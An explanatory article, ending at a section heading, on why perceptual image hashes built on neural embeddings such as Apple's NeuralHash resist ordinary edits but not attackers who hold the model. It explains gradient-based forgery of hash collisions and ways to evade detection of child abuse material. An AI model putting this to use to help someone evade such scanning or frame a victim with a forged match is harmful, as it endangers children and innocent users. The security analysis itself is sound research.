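# Why perceptual hashes built on image embeddings are vulnerable when attackers hold the model

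## Perceptual hashes, image embeddings and white-box deployment

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, and always gives the same file the same hash. A perceptual hash is a hash function that gives images that look alike the same or nearly the same code. Online services use perceptual hashes to find copies of known images. The service stores the hashes of those images in a reference database, computes the hash of each new upload, and checks whether any stored hash is close to it. Reverse image search, copyright enforcement, and the detection of terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse material all work partly in this way. Storing hashes instead of pictures is also useful for abuse material because most organisations may not lawfully hold the pictures.

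The better-known cryptographic hashes, such as SHA-256, do the opposite. If one pixel changes, about half of the output bits flip (the avalanche effect), so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. If two cryptographic hashes are equal, the files are, for practical purposes, identical. This makes cryptographic hashes useful for checking that a download arrived intact or clearing exact duplicates from a database, but useless for finding a photograph that somebody has saved again at lower quality. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, compares the two kinds and notes that perceptual hashing has a real rate of both false matches and missed matches. It also warns that a perceptual hash compares whole pictures and does not recognise the things in them, so two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but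 two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

In cryptography, a collision is any pair of different files with the same hash, and designers aim to ensure that nobody can find one. A perceptual hash cannot and should not meet that standard, because a photograph and a slightly darker copy of it ought to share a hash. For perceptual hashes, a collision is instead two images that look different but have the same hash, or hashes close enough to count as a match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, say that finding two such images should be computationally infeasible. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for deciding whether two images look different. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sorted their own pairs by eye, using criteria such as colour and composition, and counted the doubtful pairs as similar.

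### From a picture to 96 bits

The simplest perceptual hashes need no machine learning. In Ofcom's worked example, the software converts a photograph to greyscale, divides it into 25 squares, and averages the brightness of each. It then writes a 1 for each square brighter than the overall average and a 0 for each darker one. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, both widely used to detect abuse material, are far more refined, but they also rely on features chosen by people. Hashes of this kind cope well with noise and colour changes but badly with cropping, which shifts the contents of every square.

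Many newer functions take their features from a neural network instead. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and engineers train it to give versions of the same picture nearly the same embedding. The best-known example is NeuralHash, which Apple built to check photographs on customers' devices against a database of known abuse images. Apple announced this plan in 2021 and later withdrew it.

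NeuralHash first resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and rescales the colour values to run from −1 to 1. With three colours per pixel, that makes 388,800 input values. A convolutional network, which repeatedly combines neighbouring pixels, reduces them to an embedding of 128 numbers. The software then multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix of 96 rows and 128 columns to get 96 numbers, and keeps only their signs. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0, which gives a 96-bit hash.

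Each row of the matrix defines a plane (strictly, a hyperplane) through the centre of the 128-dimensional embedding space, and the matching bit records which side of that plane the embedding falls on. If the planes point in random directions, the chance that any one of them separates two embeddings is the angle between the embeddings divided by 180 degrees. Two embeddings 15 degrees apart will therefore differ, on average, in 8 of the 96 bits, and two at right angles will differ in 48. The procedure thus roughly converts the angle between two embeddings into the number of bits in which their hashes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. Engineers call this technique locality-sensitive hashing.

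The conversion is rough because an embedding may lie very near a plane, and then a trivial change to the picture moves it across and flips a bit. Systems allow for this with a matching threshold, the largest distance at which they declare a match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel showed why some allowance is needed when they looked for NeuralHash matches among 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates in a collection of celebrity portraits. When they required all 96 bits to agree, the function missed roughly two thirds. (That somewhat overstates the failure, since they counted separate photographs in almost the same pose as duplicates, and Apple built NeuralHash to recognise copies of one photograph.) Thresholds in research can be much looser than a few bits. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on hardening existing hashes, sets the threshold at 20 per cent of the bits for all eight functions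 it tests, which would allow 19 differences in a 96-bit hash. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes DinoHash, a perceptual hash for tracing AI-generated images. It follows the same steps as NeuralHash but with different components. Its network is DINOv2, a general-purpose image model whose embedding has 768 numbers. PCA whitening replaces NeuralHash's matrix. It uses statistics from a set of training images to re-express the embedding along uncorrelated axes, evens out the spread along each axis, and keeps 96 of the axes. The signs of the resulting 96 values give the bits of the hash. Whitening is meant to make each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 and to stop one bit from predicting another, which makes two unrelated images least likely to match.

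### The odds of an accidental match

If the bits do behave like that, the odds are easy to work out. Suppose that two unrelated images have hashes of 96 bits each, and that every bit is an independent toss of a fair coin. The number of places in which the hashes differ then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance that they differ in at most 8 places is

[C(96,0) + C(96,1) + … + C(96,8)] / 2⁹⁶

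where C(96,k) is the number of ways to pick k places out of 96. The sum in the brackets comes to about 1.46 × 10¹¹ and 2⁹⁶ to about 7.9 × 10²⁸, so the chance is about 1.8 in 10¹⁸. Singhi and colleagues use the same model for their false positive rate, except that they count the bits that agree, so that their threshold would be 88 where this one is 8.

Tolerating differences between hashes makes accidental matches much more likely. The chance that all 96 bits agree is only 1.3 in 10²⁹. Allowing 8 differences makes an accidental match about 146 billion times likelier, and allowing 19 raises the chance to nearly one in a billion. These figures are for a single pair, but each upload is compared with every entry in the reference database. With a million entries, the chance of a false match at 8 bits rises to about 1.8 in 10¹², which is still negligible if the bits behave like fair coin flips.

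The bits of a NeuralHash are less balanced and less independent for faces than for pictures without people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took NeuralHash's network and matrix from an iPhone and hashed 30,000 images of each of several kinds. On pictures without people, every bit came up 1 between 35 and 65 per cent of the time. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that band. The band is too wide, because it is the spread to expect within one 96-bit hash, whereas the frequency of a fair bit over 30,000 images should stay within about one percentage point of 50. Even so, the frequencies measured on pictures without people would reduce the expected number of hashes an attacker needs before two coincide only from 2^48 to 2^47.8. Bits were also more correlated on faces, where 14 per cent of pairs agreed noticeably more or less often than half the time, against 0.2 per cent for pictures without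 people.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits with NeuralHash and found 12 collisions between pictures that look different, the first after about 70,000 hashes. The portraits form about 20 billion pairs, and if each hash bit were a fair coin flip, the expected number of exact matches among them would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. The researchers estimate that NeuralHash behaves on faces like an ideal hash of about 31 bits. PhotoDNA's hashes are 1,152 bits long but behave like ideal hashes of 29 to 34 bits, depending on the threshold, so length alone does little to prevent collisions. The portraits are mostly frontal and well lit, and a more varied collection might well produce fewer collisions. An equal number of pictures without people produced none. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their 12 collisions as the first exact ones in NeuralHash that nobody engineered, but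 Ofcom had already reproduced one in 2022 from ImageNet.

Apple's own measurement supports the same conclusion. In the threat model review it published for the scanning plan, Apple (2021) reports comparing 100 million innocent photographs with the hashes of known abuse images and getting 3 false matches. That rate is excellent for a single photograph, but it is far higher than it would be if the hash bits were fair coin tosses. Even with 8 bits of tolerance, coin tosses would produce that rate only with a database of about 16 billion hashes, far more than any such collection holds.

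All these figures, both calculated and measured, assume that nobody is choosing the images. They give the chance that a picture taken for some other reason happens to land near a stored hash, not the difficulty of finding a picture that does. An enormous number of such pictures exist, because at 8 bits per colour value NeuralHash has about 2 to the power of three million possible inputs and only 2⁹⁶ possible hashes. Inputs also outnumber outputs for every cryptographic hash, but no known method of finding a collision in a good one beats trying inputs more or less blindly, so a small probability does mean a long search. For a hash made from an embedding, a separate argument is needed to show that rare matches are also hard to find.

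### Two properties under one name

Papers on hashing use "robust" in two senses. The first, transformation robustness, is how little the hash changes under ordinary edits such as compression or resizing. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* illustrates it with a colour photograph and its black-and-white version, which have the same NeuralHash. Researchers measure it by applying a list of edits to a batch of images and averaging the share of hash bits that stay the same.

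Adversarial robustness is the stability of the hash under small changes that an attacker chooses in order to alter it. It depends on the worst case rather than the average, because the attacker can pick the most damaging change of a given size. A common limit is 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value, which people hardly notice. A function may be very robust to everyday edits and still do badly here, since no list of edits comes close to covering the ways in which 388,800 values can change together. Ofcom reports that perceptual hashes excel at handling everyday edits, but that deliberate manipulation can defeat them while the picture still looks the same to a person.

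The phrase "robust embedding" can mean that an embedding is stable under ordinary edits or under changes an attacker chooses. Engineers trained DINOv2 to give stable features under crops, blur and colour changes, which is a good reason to build a hash on it but doesn't show whether the hash would withstand an attacker. Singhi and colleagues recognise this and add a separate round of training against attacker-chosen changes to obtain the second kind of robustness, though their abstract claims both kinds in a single sentence. *Double Down on Defense* separately tests ordinary transformations, attacker-chosen changes and accidental matches between unrelated images.

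The accidental matches need their own test because neither kind of robustness rules out collisions. A function that gives every image the hash 000…0 is perfectly robust in both senses, since no edit or attacker can change the hash, yet every pair of images collides. Robustness limits how far the hash moves when an image changes slightly, while collision resistance requires images that look different to have hashes that stay far apart, even if an attacker modifies the images. Robustness can still make forgery easier to detect, because a forger who cannot move the hash far with small changes has to make larger ones, which somebody may notice.

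### Who attacks, and with what

The attacker may be the user whose device runs the hash. This user has access to the function and may want to evade detection by changing a known image so that it no longer matches its own stored hash. In another scenario, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe, someone sends a victim an innocent-looking picture with the same hash as an illegal one, so that the system flags the victim. The forged picture has to match an entry in the reference database, so the sender needs a second preimage, an image made to match the hash of one particular given image. An attacker who wants only to discredit the function has an easier task, because any collision between two different-looking pictures, meaning that they share a hash, is enough.

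Other attackers are outsiders, who have no copy of the function and can only submit pictures to a service and watch what happens. They are in a weak position while the function stays on the company's servers. Once it ships inside a consumer product, few attackers remain outsiders, because they can get a copy by buying the product.

The last attacker is someone who controls the database. An operator, or a body that supplies the operator with hashes, can delete entries or add ones that do not belong. Ofcom describes a subtler attack, in which someone slightly alters an image that does belong in the database so that it has the same hash as an innocent picture. Anyone who shares the innocent picture triggers a match, and inspecting the source material does not reveal the problem. Apple assumed that the database could be corrupted, through error or coercion, because the company could not lawfully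 look at the images behind the hashes it received.

An attacker who obtains a hash may also try to reconstruct the image from the information the hash retains. Full recovery is not possible, according to Ofcom, but researchers have produced candidate images that resemble the original. This limits how far hashes can be lengthened to reduce accidental matches, because more bits reveal more about the image.

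What these attackers can achieve depends on what they know, and the two extremes are usually called white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker has the hash function itself, including any network weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network computes), and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can submit images and see outputs but cannot see inside the function. *Double Down on Defense* also gives its white-box attacker the matching rule, the threshold and the details of the defence. Its black-box attacker has an advantage too, since each query returns the actual Hamming distance, while a real service might return only a yes or no, or nothing.

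An attacker's knowledge is best considered in parts, because a system can reveal some and hide others. With the model's weights, an attacker can compute hashes and gradients independently. With the threshold, a forger knows how close two hashes must be to match. The reference hashes supply targets, but hiding them is only partial protection, since anyone with the function and a copy of a known image can compute that image's reference hash. Match results let an attacker check whether an attempt has worked. Apple's plan left the function open to inspection on the device, encrypted the reference hashes, and concealed from the device whether anything had matched. An attacker on that phone would have white-box access to the hash function but almost no knowledge of the database.

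The white-box attacker's main advantage is the ability to compute gradients. NeuralHash computes 96 numbers and then keeps only their signs. The gradient of one of these numbers is a list with an entry for each of the 388,800 input values, giving the rate at which the number would change if that input increased slightly. A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, and calculus gives the rate of change for each one, so a single backward pass through the network produces the whole list. This takes computation of the same order as computing a hash. Engineers use the same calculation to train networks, but they adjust the weights instead of the image. An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient from queries. Changing the inputs one at a time would take 388,800 queries for a single gradient. Statistical estimates need far fewer, but they are noisy, and the service may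 log each query.

A model on a device should be treated as white-box whether or not its maker publishes it. The maker can encrypt the file and disguise the code around it, but the phone has to use the unencrypted weights to run the network, and the attacker controls the phone. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reported that a developer rebuilt NeuralHash from a version of iOS in which the code was hidden. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* found neither the extraction nor the colliding pair that soon followed surprising. Apple had promised that outside researchers could inspect the code, as part of its argument for trusting the system. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that scanning on the device rules out a secret design. An attacker also doesn't have to repeat the extraction for each device, because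 every iPhone carries the same network, and once one person has converted it to a standard format, anyone with an ordinary computer can run it.

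## The argument that a published hash cannot resist collisions

Every hash function whose output is shorter than its input has collisions, including SHA-256, so a published hash resists them only if nobody can find one in a reasonable time. The argument against published perceptual hashes is that their collisions are easy to find. These hashes are useful because similar images get similar hashes, but this also lets an attacker work out which small changes to an image bring its hash closer to a target.

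### How long a blind search takes

An attacker with no guidance has to hash pictures until two hashes match. If the hashes behave like random 96-bit numbers, any two pictures match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶. N pictures form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matches is about N²/2⁹⁷. At N = 2⁴⁸, which cryptographers call the birthday bound, the expected number is one half and the chance of at least one collision is about 39 per cent. Computing 2⁴⁸ hashes at a million per second takes about nine years.

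The birthday bound applies to an attacker who will accept any two colliding images. A forger who has to match one particular image (a second-preimage attack) gets no benefit from the number of pairs and should expect to need about 2⁹⁶ evaluations, which would take about 2.5 quadrillion years at the same speed.

A matching threshold lowers both figures, because each picture then matches many nearby hashes instead of one. For a 96-bit hash with independent, uniformly random bits, the approximate numbers of evaluations are as follows.

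| Bits allowed to differ | To match any two pictures | To match one given picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 8 | 7.4 × 10⁸ | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 19 | 33,000 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |

*Double Down on Defense* counts two hashes as a match if they differ in at most 20 per cent of their bits. At that threshold, even an ideal 96-bit hash, whose bits are random and independent, would let a forger match a chosen database entry after about a billion blind attempts, which ordinary computers can manage. Matching any one of a million entries would take about a million times fewer attempts. Real hashes are weaker than this ideal, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel needed only about 2¹⁶ evaluations to find their first NeuralHash collision. An attacker who holds the function does not need to search blindly.

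### Why near misses help the attacker

Because of the avalanche effect, a file that is almost right has a cryptographic hash no closer to the target than any other file's, so the attacker learns nothing from a near miss.

A perceptual hash cannot conceal near misses. One photograph can be changed into an unrelated one through hundreds of intermediate pictures, each of which looks the same as the one before. For neighbouring pictures to match, their hashes can differ by no more than the matching threshold. If the threshold is 8 bits and the hashes of the two photographs differ in 48, the hash must change in at least six steps, and anyone who computes the hashes along the way can see the distance to the target fall. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attribute the weakness of perceptual hashes under attack to their most useful feature, robustness to small modifications.

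Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, describe an ideal function that gives a picture the same hash as a similar earlier one and gives every other picture a random hash. No fixed function can meet this ideal everywhere, because somewhere along the chain of pictures two neighbours that look the same must have different hashes. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, cite lower bounds which suggest that no hash can give similar inputs equal codes with only negligible failures.

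A designer could still try to make the hash change rarely and abruptly, so that it stays uninformative between changes. That would hinder an attacker who sees only finished hashes. But a white-box attacker also sees the numbers whose signs determine the hash bits, and those numbers change smoothly even when none of the bits do.

### A hash of four pixels

A two-bit hash shows how an attacker uses these numbers. The picture being hashed has four pixels, p₁ to p₄, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first bit is 1 if p₁ − p₂ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second bit is set the same way from p₃ − p₄. The picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.55, 0.45) has differences of 0.2 and 0.1, so its hash is 11.

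Suppose the target hash is 00. The attacker can see from the formula that they need to darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two. Darkening p₁ slightly does not flip the first bit, but it reduces the difference of 0.2, so the attacker knows the change helped. The picture (0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51) has two differences of −0.02 and hashes to 00. Reaching it changes two pixels by 0.11 and two by 0.06, or about 28 and 15 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which anybody would notice.

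With more pixels, the changes can be much smaller. We now take each bit to be the sign of a weighted sum of all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, where every weight is +1 or −1. We assume that the values, measured from their average, are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.25. We also assume that the weight patterns of different bits are orthogonal, so a change along one pattern does not change the other sums.

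Because the terms of each sum are independent, they largely cancel, and the sum typically lies only about 0.25 × √150,528 ≈ 97 from zero. The attacker can choose changes that do not cancel. Moving every value by δ in the direction set by its weight shifts the sum by 150,528 × δ, so reaching zero takes a δ of 97/150,528, or about 0.16 of a grey level.

An unrelated target differs in 48 of the 96 bits on average. To flip them all, the attacker adds together 48 such patterns. At any single value some patterns push up and others push down, so the total grows with the square root of 48 and not with 48 itself. The typical change per value, as a root mean square, is

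0.25 × √(48/150,528) = 0.25/56 ≈ 0.0045

or about 1.1 grey levels out of 255. A handful of the 150,528 values would move by about 5 levels. This is well within the common limit of 8.

A matching threshold further reduces the change a forgery needs, because the attacker can skip the bits that take the largest changes to flip. If the sums follow a normal distribution, allowing 8 wrong bits lowers the typical change from 1.1 grey levels to about 0.7, and allowing 19 lowers it to about 0.4.

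Real images and networks break these assumptions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and a hash may respond mainly to broad areas of light and dark. Suppose that all the values in each block of 16 by 16 pixels, across all three colours, move together, and that the hash uses only the block averages. The picture then has 196 independent quantities instead of 150,528, and the same formula gives 0.25 × √(48/196) ≈ 0.12, or about 32 grey levels, which anyone would notice. The small figure of 1.1 therefore requires a hash that is sensitive to fine detail that varies independently from place to place. Pixel values must also be whole numbers between 0 and 255, and a network is not a weighted sum.

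### From weighted sums to networks

Close to any one picture, though, a network behaves almost like a set of weighted sums. Write z(x) for the 96 numbers that NeuralHash computes from picture x before it keeps their signs. If the attacker adds a small change d to the picture, then

z(x + d) ≈ z(x) + J d

where J is a table of numbers with 96 rows and 388,800 columns. Each row is the gradient of one of the 96 numbers, so its entries play the part that the weights of +1 and −1 played above. In the four-pixel hash, J has the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and the formula is exact.

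The attacker decides how far each of the 96 numbers has to move and lists these amounts as c. Numbers with the wrong sign have to move slightly past zero, and the rest can stay where they are. The attacker then solves J d = c, a system of 96 equations in 388,800 unknowns. If no gradient is a combination of the others, the system has a solution for every c, and therefore for every possible target hash. It also has infinitely many solutions, because the attacker can add any change that leaves all 96 numbers the same, and these changes form a space of 388,704 dimensions. The attacker can choose among the solutions, for instance to keep the change out of smooth areas where it would show.

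The smallest solution, measured by ordinary Euclidean length, is

d = Jᵀ(J Jᵀ)⁻¹c

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The length of d is at most the length of c divided by the smallest singular value of J. That value measures how strongly the 96 numbers respond to the picture in the combination that responds least.

A solution may exist but be too large to be useful. If the numbers are far on the wrong side of zero, c is large and d grows in proportion. Halving every gradient also doubles d, which is why robust training tries to make the function less responsive. A large d is also needed when two gradients are nearly parallel but the target requires their numbers to move in opposite directions. If two gradients of length 1 are at right angles, moving one number up by 1 and the other down by 1 takes a change of length 1.4. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99, it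 takes a change of length 14.

The approximation also gets worse as d grows. An attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradients at the new picture and continue, but this search can stall, and no theorem guarantees that it will reach the target hash. The algebra shows only that, when inputs far outnumber bits, there will usually be a direction that brings the hash closer to any chosen target. How far the attacker has to go in total has to be measured.

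The same reasoning applies to some functions that are not neural networks. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) found that its white-box search also worked on simple hashes without learned parts, since most of their steps have gradients too. Prokos and colleagues reported that neither PhotoDNA nor PDQ was differentiable from end to end, so they had to estimate gradients from the outputs. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) have since given a mathematical description of a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The function is differentiable and piecewise linear, so the equation J d = c is exact within each piece. They used the description to find exact collisions and second preimages.

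### NeuralHash is approximately linear

There is evidence that the linear approximation holds for NeuralHash over much longer distances than a single small step. Bhatia and Meng blended pairs of images pixel by pixel, in proportions running from all of one to all of the other, and hashed each blend. Under their ideal, a half-and-half blend would match each parent in about half its bits, since it looks like neither. In NeuralHash, the agreement with each parent instead changed roughly linearly with the proportions. Averages over many pairs from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, showed the same pattern, with narrow confidence intervals.

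Bhatia and Meng conclude that the function is approximately linear in its inputs, which is slightly stronger than the curves support. The curves plot the number of matching bits and show that bits flip at a fairly steady rate as one picture is blended into another. A function that took weighted sums of the inputs and kept only their signs would behave like that, and the hash of a halfway blend would match each parent's hash in about three quarters of the bits. Other functions could produce similar curves, and the gradients may still differ a good deal between pictures. But steady flipping is enough to guide a search, and Bhatia and Meng did not use the network's weights.

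In one experiment, researchers mixed 250 pictures in varying proportions and searched for mixtures whose hashes came close to those of 150 other pictures. No search produced an exact collision. On average, the best mixtures matched about 80 per cent of the target's bits, differing in 19 out of 96, which is about six standard deviations better than chance. Each search evaluated roughly 1,100 mixtures. With an ideal hash, the best of 1,100 attempts would be a little over three standard deviations better than chance, and coming within 19 bits of a given target would take about a billion attempts. However, the mixtures are poor forgeries. They look like superimposed photographs and often share colours and shapes with the target picture.

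Because of the same regularity, a hash contains information about its picture. Given only a hash, Bhatia and Meng could guess which of the ten classes its picture belonged to with more than 10% accuracy.

Their remedy is to pass the finished NeuralHash through SHA-256, which keeps equal hashes equal but makes hashes that differ by even one bit unrelated. With this step added, the search for near-collisions did much worse, and guesses about an image's class fell to chance. They acknowledge that the step does nothing against evasion. It also rules out a matching threshold, because SHA-256 doesn't preserve the closeness of similar hashes. It doesn't hinder a white-box attacker either, who can stop the computation before SHA-256 is applied and look for collisions there. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* explains that this is enough because two images that agree at any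 intermediate stage get the same result from all later stages.

### An evader is tied to one picture and a forger is not

So far the forger has been making small changes to a picture, as an evader would. An evader has to stay close to the original image to keep it recognisable. A forger does not have this constraint and can use any innocent-looking image whose hash matches the target, such as a holiday snap, a cartoon or a photograph of a hamburger.

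The choice between cryptographic and perceptual hashes is partly a choice between these two attackers. Educated Guesswork's *Perceptual versus cryptographic hashes for CSAM scanning* argues that perceptual hashes make evasion harder for people who do not know the algorithm but make forgery easier for people who do. This trade-off is a good one while a company keeps the function on its servers. Educated Guesswork argues that evasion and forgery both become easy once the function is public.

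The difference between the attackers matters for any defence that guarantees stability under small changes. Suppose a proof certifies a radius around every image in the reference database, so that no change smaller than the radius affects the match. This stops small evasions but does not prevent collisions, because a photograph of a hamburger can lie far outside the radius and still have a matching hash.

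A stronger guarantee would also cover every innocent photograph, so that no small change could turn it into a match. A forger would then have to make larger changes or start from a picture that the proof does not cover. With the standard deviation of 0.25 used above, two unrelated pictures typically differ by about 90 grey levels at each value, so a certified radius of 8 levels covers very little of the distance between them. The forger can go beyond that radius by drawing something new, and can try thousands of starting pictures and keep the best, while an evader has only one picture to start from.

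The image needs to look innocent only if a person will see it. Coloured noise can trigger a system that acts on matches automatically. If a person reviews each match, either the forgery must be a plausible picture that the reviewer would mistake for the target, or the sender must gain something from the review itself. Prokos and colleagues therefore consider only meaningful collisions, since a pair that differs by one flipped bit in the file harms nobody.

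Although the attackers differ, one forged picture can show both ways a hash fails. The picture looks the same as the innocent photograph the forger started from but has a different hash, so the function was too sensitive. It also has the same hash as the target despite looking different, so the function was too invariant. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows the same for image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category. Training against small changes directly addresses the excess sensitivity. If the forger draws a new picture instead of altering an existing one, only the excess invariance explains the match.

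### Whether more invariance means more collisions

This suggests that efforts to make hashes more stable could make forgery easier. If the hash stays the same under some edit, each picture shares its hash with its edited versions, with their edited versions, and so on. Every invariance engineers add therefore merges sets of pictures that used to have separate hashes. For example, according to Deryck and colleagues, PhotoDNA's hash depends on only part of each pixel's colour information, so any two pictures that agree on that part have the same hash.

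This point is easy to overstate, because the average number of possible pictures per code is the same however the function divides them among the 2⁹⁶ codes. Added invariance increases the number of pictures that share a code with a given picture, but it can raise the average per used code only by leaving some codes unused. Which pictures share a code matters more. A photograph can share its code with a billion recompressed copies of itself without harm, but if two pictures that look nothing alike share a code, that is a collision.

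Experiments on classifiers show that networks give the same output for some pictures that people would tell apart. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that runs backwards as well as forwards, which let them change everything about a picture that did not affect the network's outputs. On ImageNet they produced images of different things for which the network gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories. An ordinary network, ResNet-152, had the same weakness. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the category but does not reward it for representing the rest of the picture.

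Training for robustness can make this worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a handwritten-digit classifier that was proven to label 87 per cent of test images correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit to make human judges see a different digit. On 100 automatically generated images, the classifier kept the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched the judges' labels only about 60 per cent of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it matched them 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

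A limit of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, far more than anyone proposes for photographs, and digits are unusually simple pictures. But Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained against changes below 0.1 were already more prone to this error than an undefended model, and that training against larger changes increased it. The likely cause is that pixel distance poorly measures what people see. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as adding imperceptible random noise, so any radius that includes the noisy image also includes the pineapple.

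Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues extended the finding to photographs in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023). They changed a picture of a goose into one that people would take for a dog, while the network remained highly confident that it was a goose. This worked for nearly every combination of five pictures that they tried, both on an ordinary network and on one trained to resist attacker-chosen changes, although faint traces of the starting picture sometimes remained with the robust network.

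These experiments concern classifiers, which are meant to treat all geese alike. A perceptual hash has to distinguish one photograph of a goose from another, so its training has to preserve more detail. Balasubramanian and colleagues also held only one number constant, the confidence in a single category, whereas a forger has to get 96 signs right, or 88 with a threshold of 8. This barely reduces the number of free directions, from 388,799 to 388,704, but the extra conditions may rule out the directions that lead to a different-looking picture.

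### The reply from perception

Defenders of perceptual hashing can answer that the problem is the wrong kind of invariance. If a hash stayed the same only under changes that people ignore, two pictures with the same hash would always look alike. A forger who matched the target's hash would then have made a picture that resembled the target and no longer looked innocent.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They changed one photograph until its embedding was close to that of a second, target photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the starting photograph. With a robust network, trained against small attacker-chosen changes, the result came to resemble the target. When they limited how much the photograph could change, the robust network's embedding stayed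 far from the target's until the limit was much larger than any used in training. The effect also held for pictures from categories missing from the training set.

Tramèr and colleagues mention this result and do not dispute it. They say their own finding concerns the classifier's final answer and implies nothing about the layers inside. Much of the difference may come from how many numbers an attacker has to match. Balasubramanian and colleagues held one number fixed and could turn a goose into a dog even in a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues tried to match an entire embedding, which in their type of network has 2,048 numbers, and got a picture that looked like the target. A 96-bit hash lies between the two, and the attacker has to match only signs, which is much easier than matching exact values. Engstrom and colleagues also used only one search method, and its failure to find a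 deceptive picture does not prove that none exists.

Taken literally, the reply is also too strong, because there are more visibly different pictures than 96-bit codes. A standard counting argument from coding theory shows that there is a set of at least 2¹⁹³ patterns of 1,024 black or white tiles in which any two patterns differ in at least a quarter of the tiles. Some of these patterns must share a 96-bit hash, however well the function imitates human vision. The designer can only hope that such pairs are rare among pictures of interest and that nobody can find them.

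It is also unclear how anyone would build a hash that ignores exactly what people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always places pictures of the same category closer together than pictures of different categories is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure and one labelled example of each category, one could classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of its nearest example. The corresponding function for hashing would have to determine in every case whether two pictures look alike to a person, which is the problem that perceptual hashing is meant to solve.

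### Public hashes with a proof

When similarity has an exact definition, a public hash can resist an attacker who knows everything about it. *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions* (Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin, 2021) constructs such a hash for strings of bits, where two strings count as similar if they differ in fewer than t places. Even an attacker who sees the function before choosing the strings cannot find a pair whose hashes give the wrong answer about whether the strings are similar, unless the attacker can solve a well-studied lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

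The construction compares hashes with a separate procedure rather than by counting differing bits. The procedure subtracts one hash from the other and tries to recover the individual places where the original strings differ. If there are only a few, it recovers and counts them. If there are too many, the recovery fails and the procedure classifies the strings as dissimilar. A forger can use any information the hash reveals, but can only obtain a match by producing a string that really is close to the target. However, Fleischhacker and colleagues prove that any such hash needs roughly as many bits as the threshold t, so a short code cannot tolerate many differences.

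Asghar and colleagues apply the idea to pictures. Their function compares two pictures across all pixel values. It adds up the amounts by which one is brighter than the other and, separately, the amounts by which it is darker, and declares a match if both totals are within a limit. They prove that an attacker who knows the function cannot make two pictures within the limit fail to match. They also show that two pictures far apart are unlikely to match by chance, and give some evidence that a deliberate search for such a collision would take a lot of computation, but they have no proof that an attacker who chooses the pictures cannot find one.

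The hashes of Asghar and colleagues take t × log₂ n bits, where t is the total pixel difference tolerated and n is the number of values in the picture. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels hashed as a whole, the hash becomes as long as the picture itself once the tolerance reaches about half a grey level per value on average. Asghar and colleagues divide such pictures into 1,000 blocks to keep the computation manageable, and still need between 0.01 and 0.26 seconds per block, depending on the tolerance. Total pixel difference is also a poor measure of how similar two pictures look to people. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its values, and cropping changes them even more, so the function would miss many of the everyday copies that perceptual hashes are meant to find.

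## What attacks on published embedding hashes have achieved

The equations in the last section don't determine how much a forger has to alter an image or how often the search gets stuck. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers measured both on hashes that had not been trained to resist attacks. A forgery that matched a fixed hash function in 2021 still matches it, but a visibly distorted forgery or a failed search from that year may reflect only the tools available then.

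### Exact collisions on nine hashes

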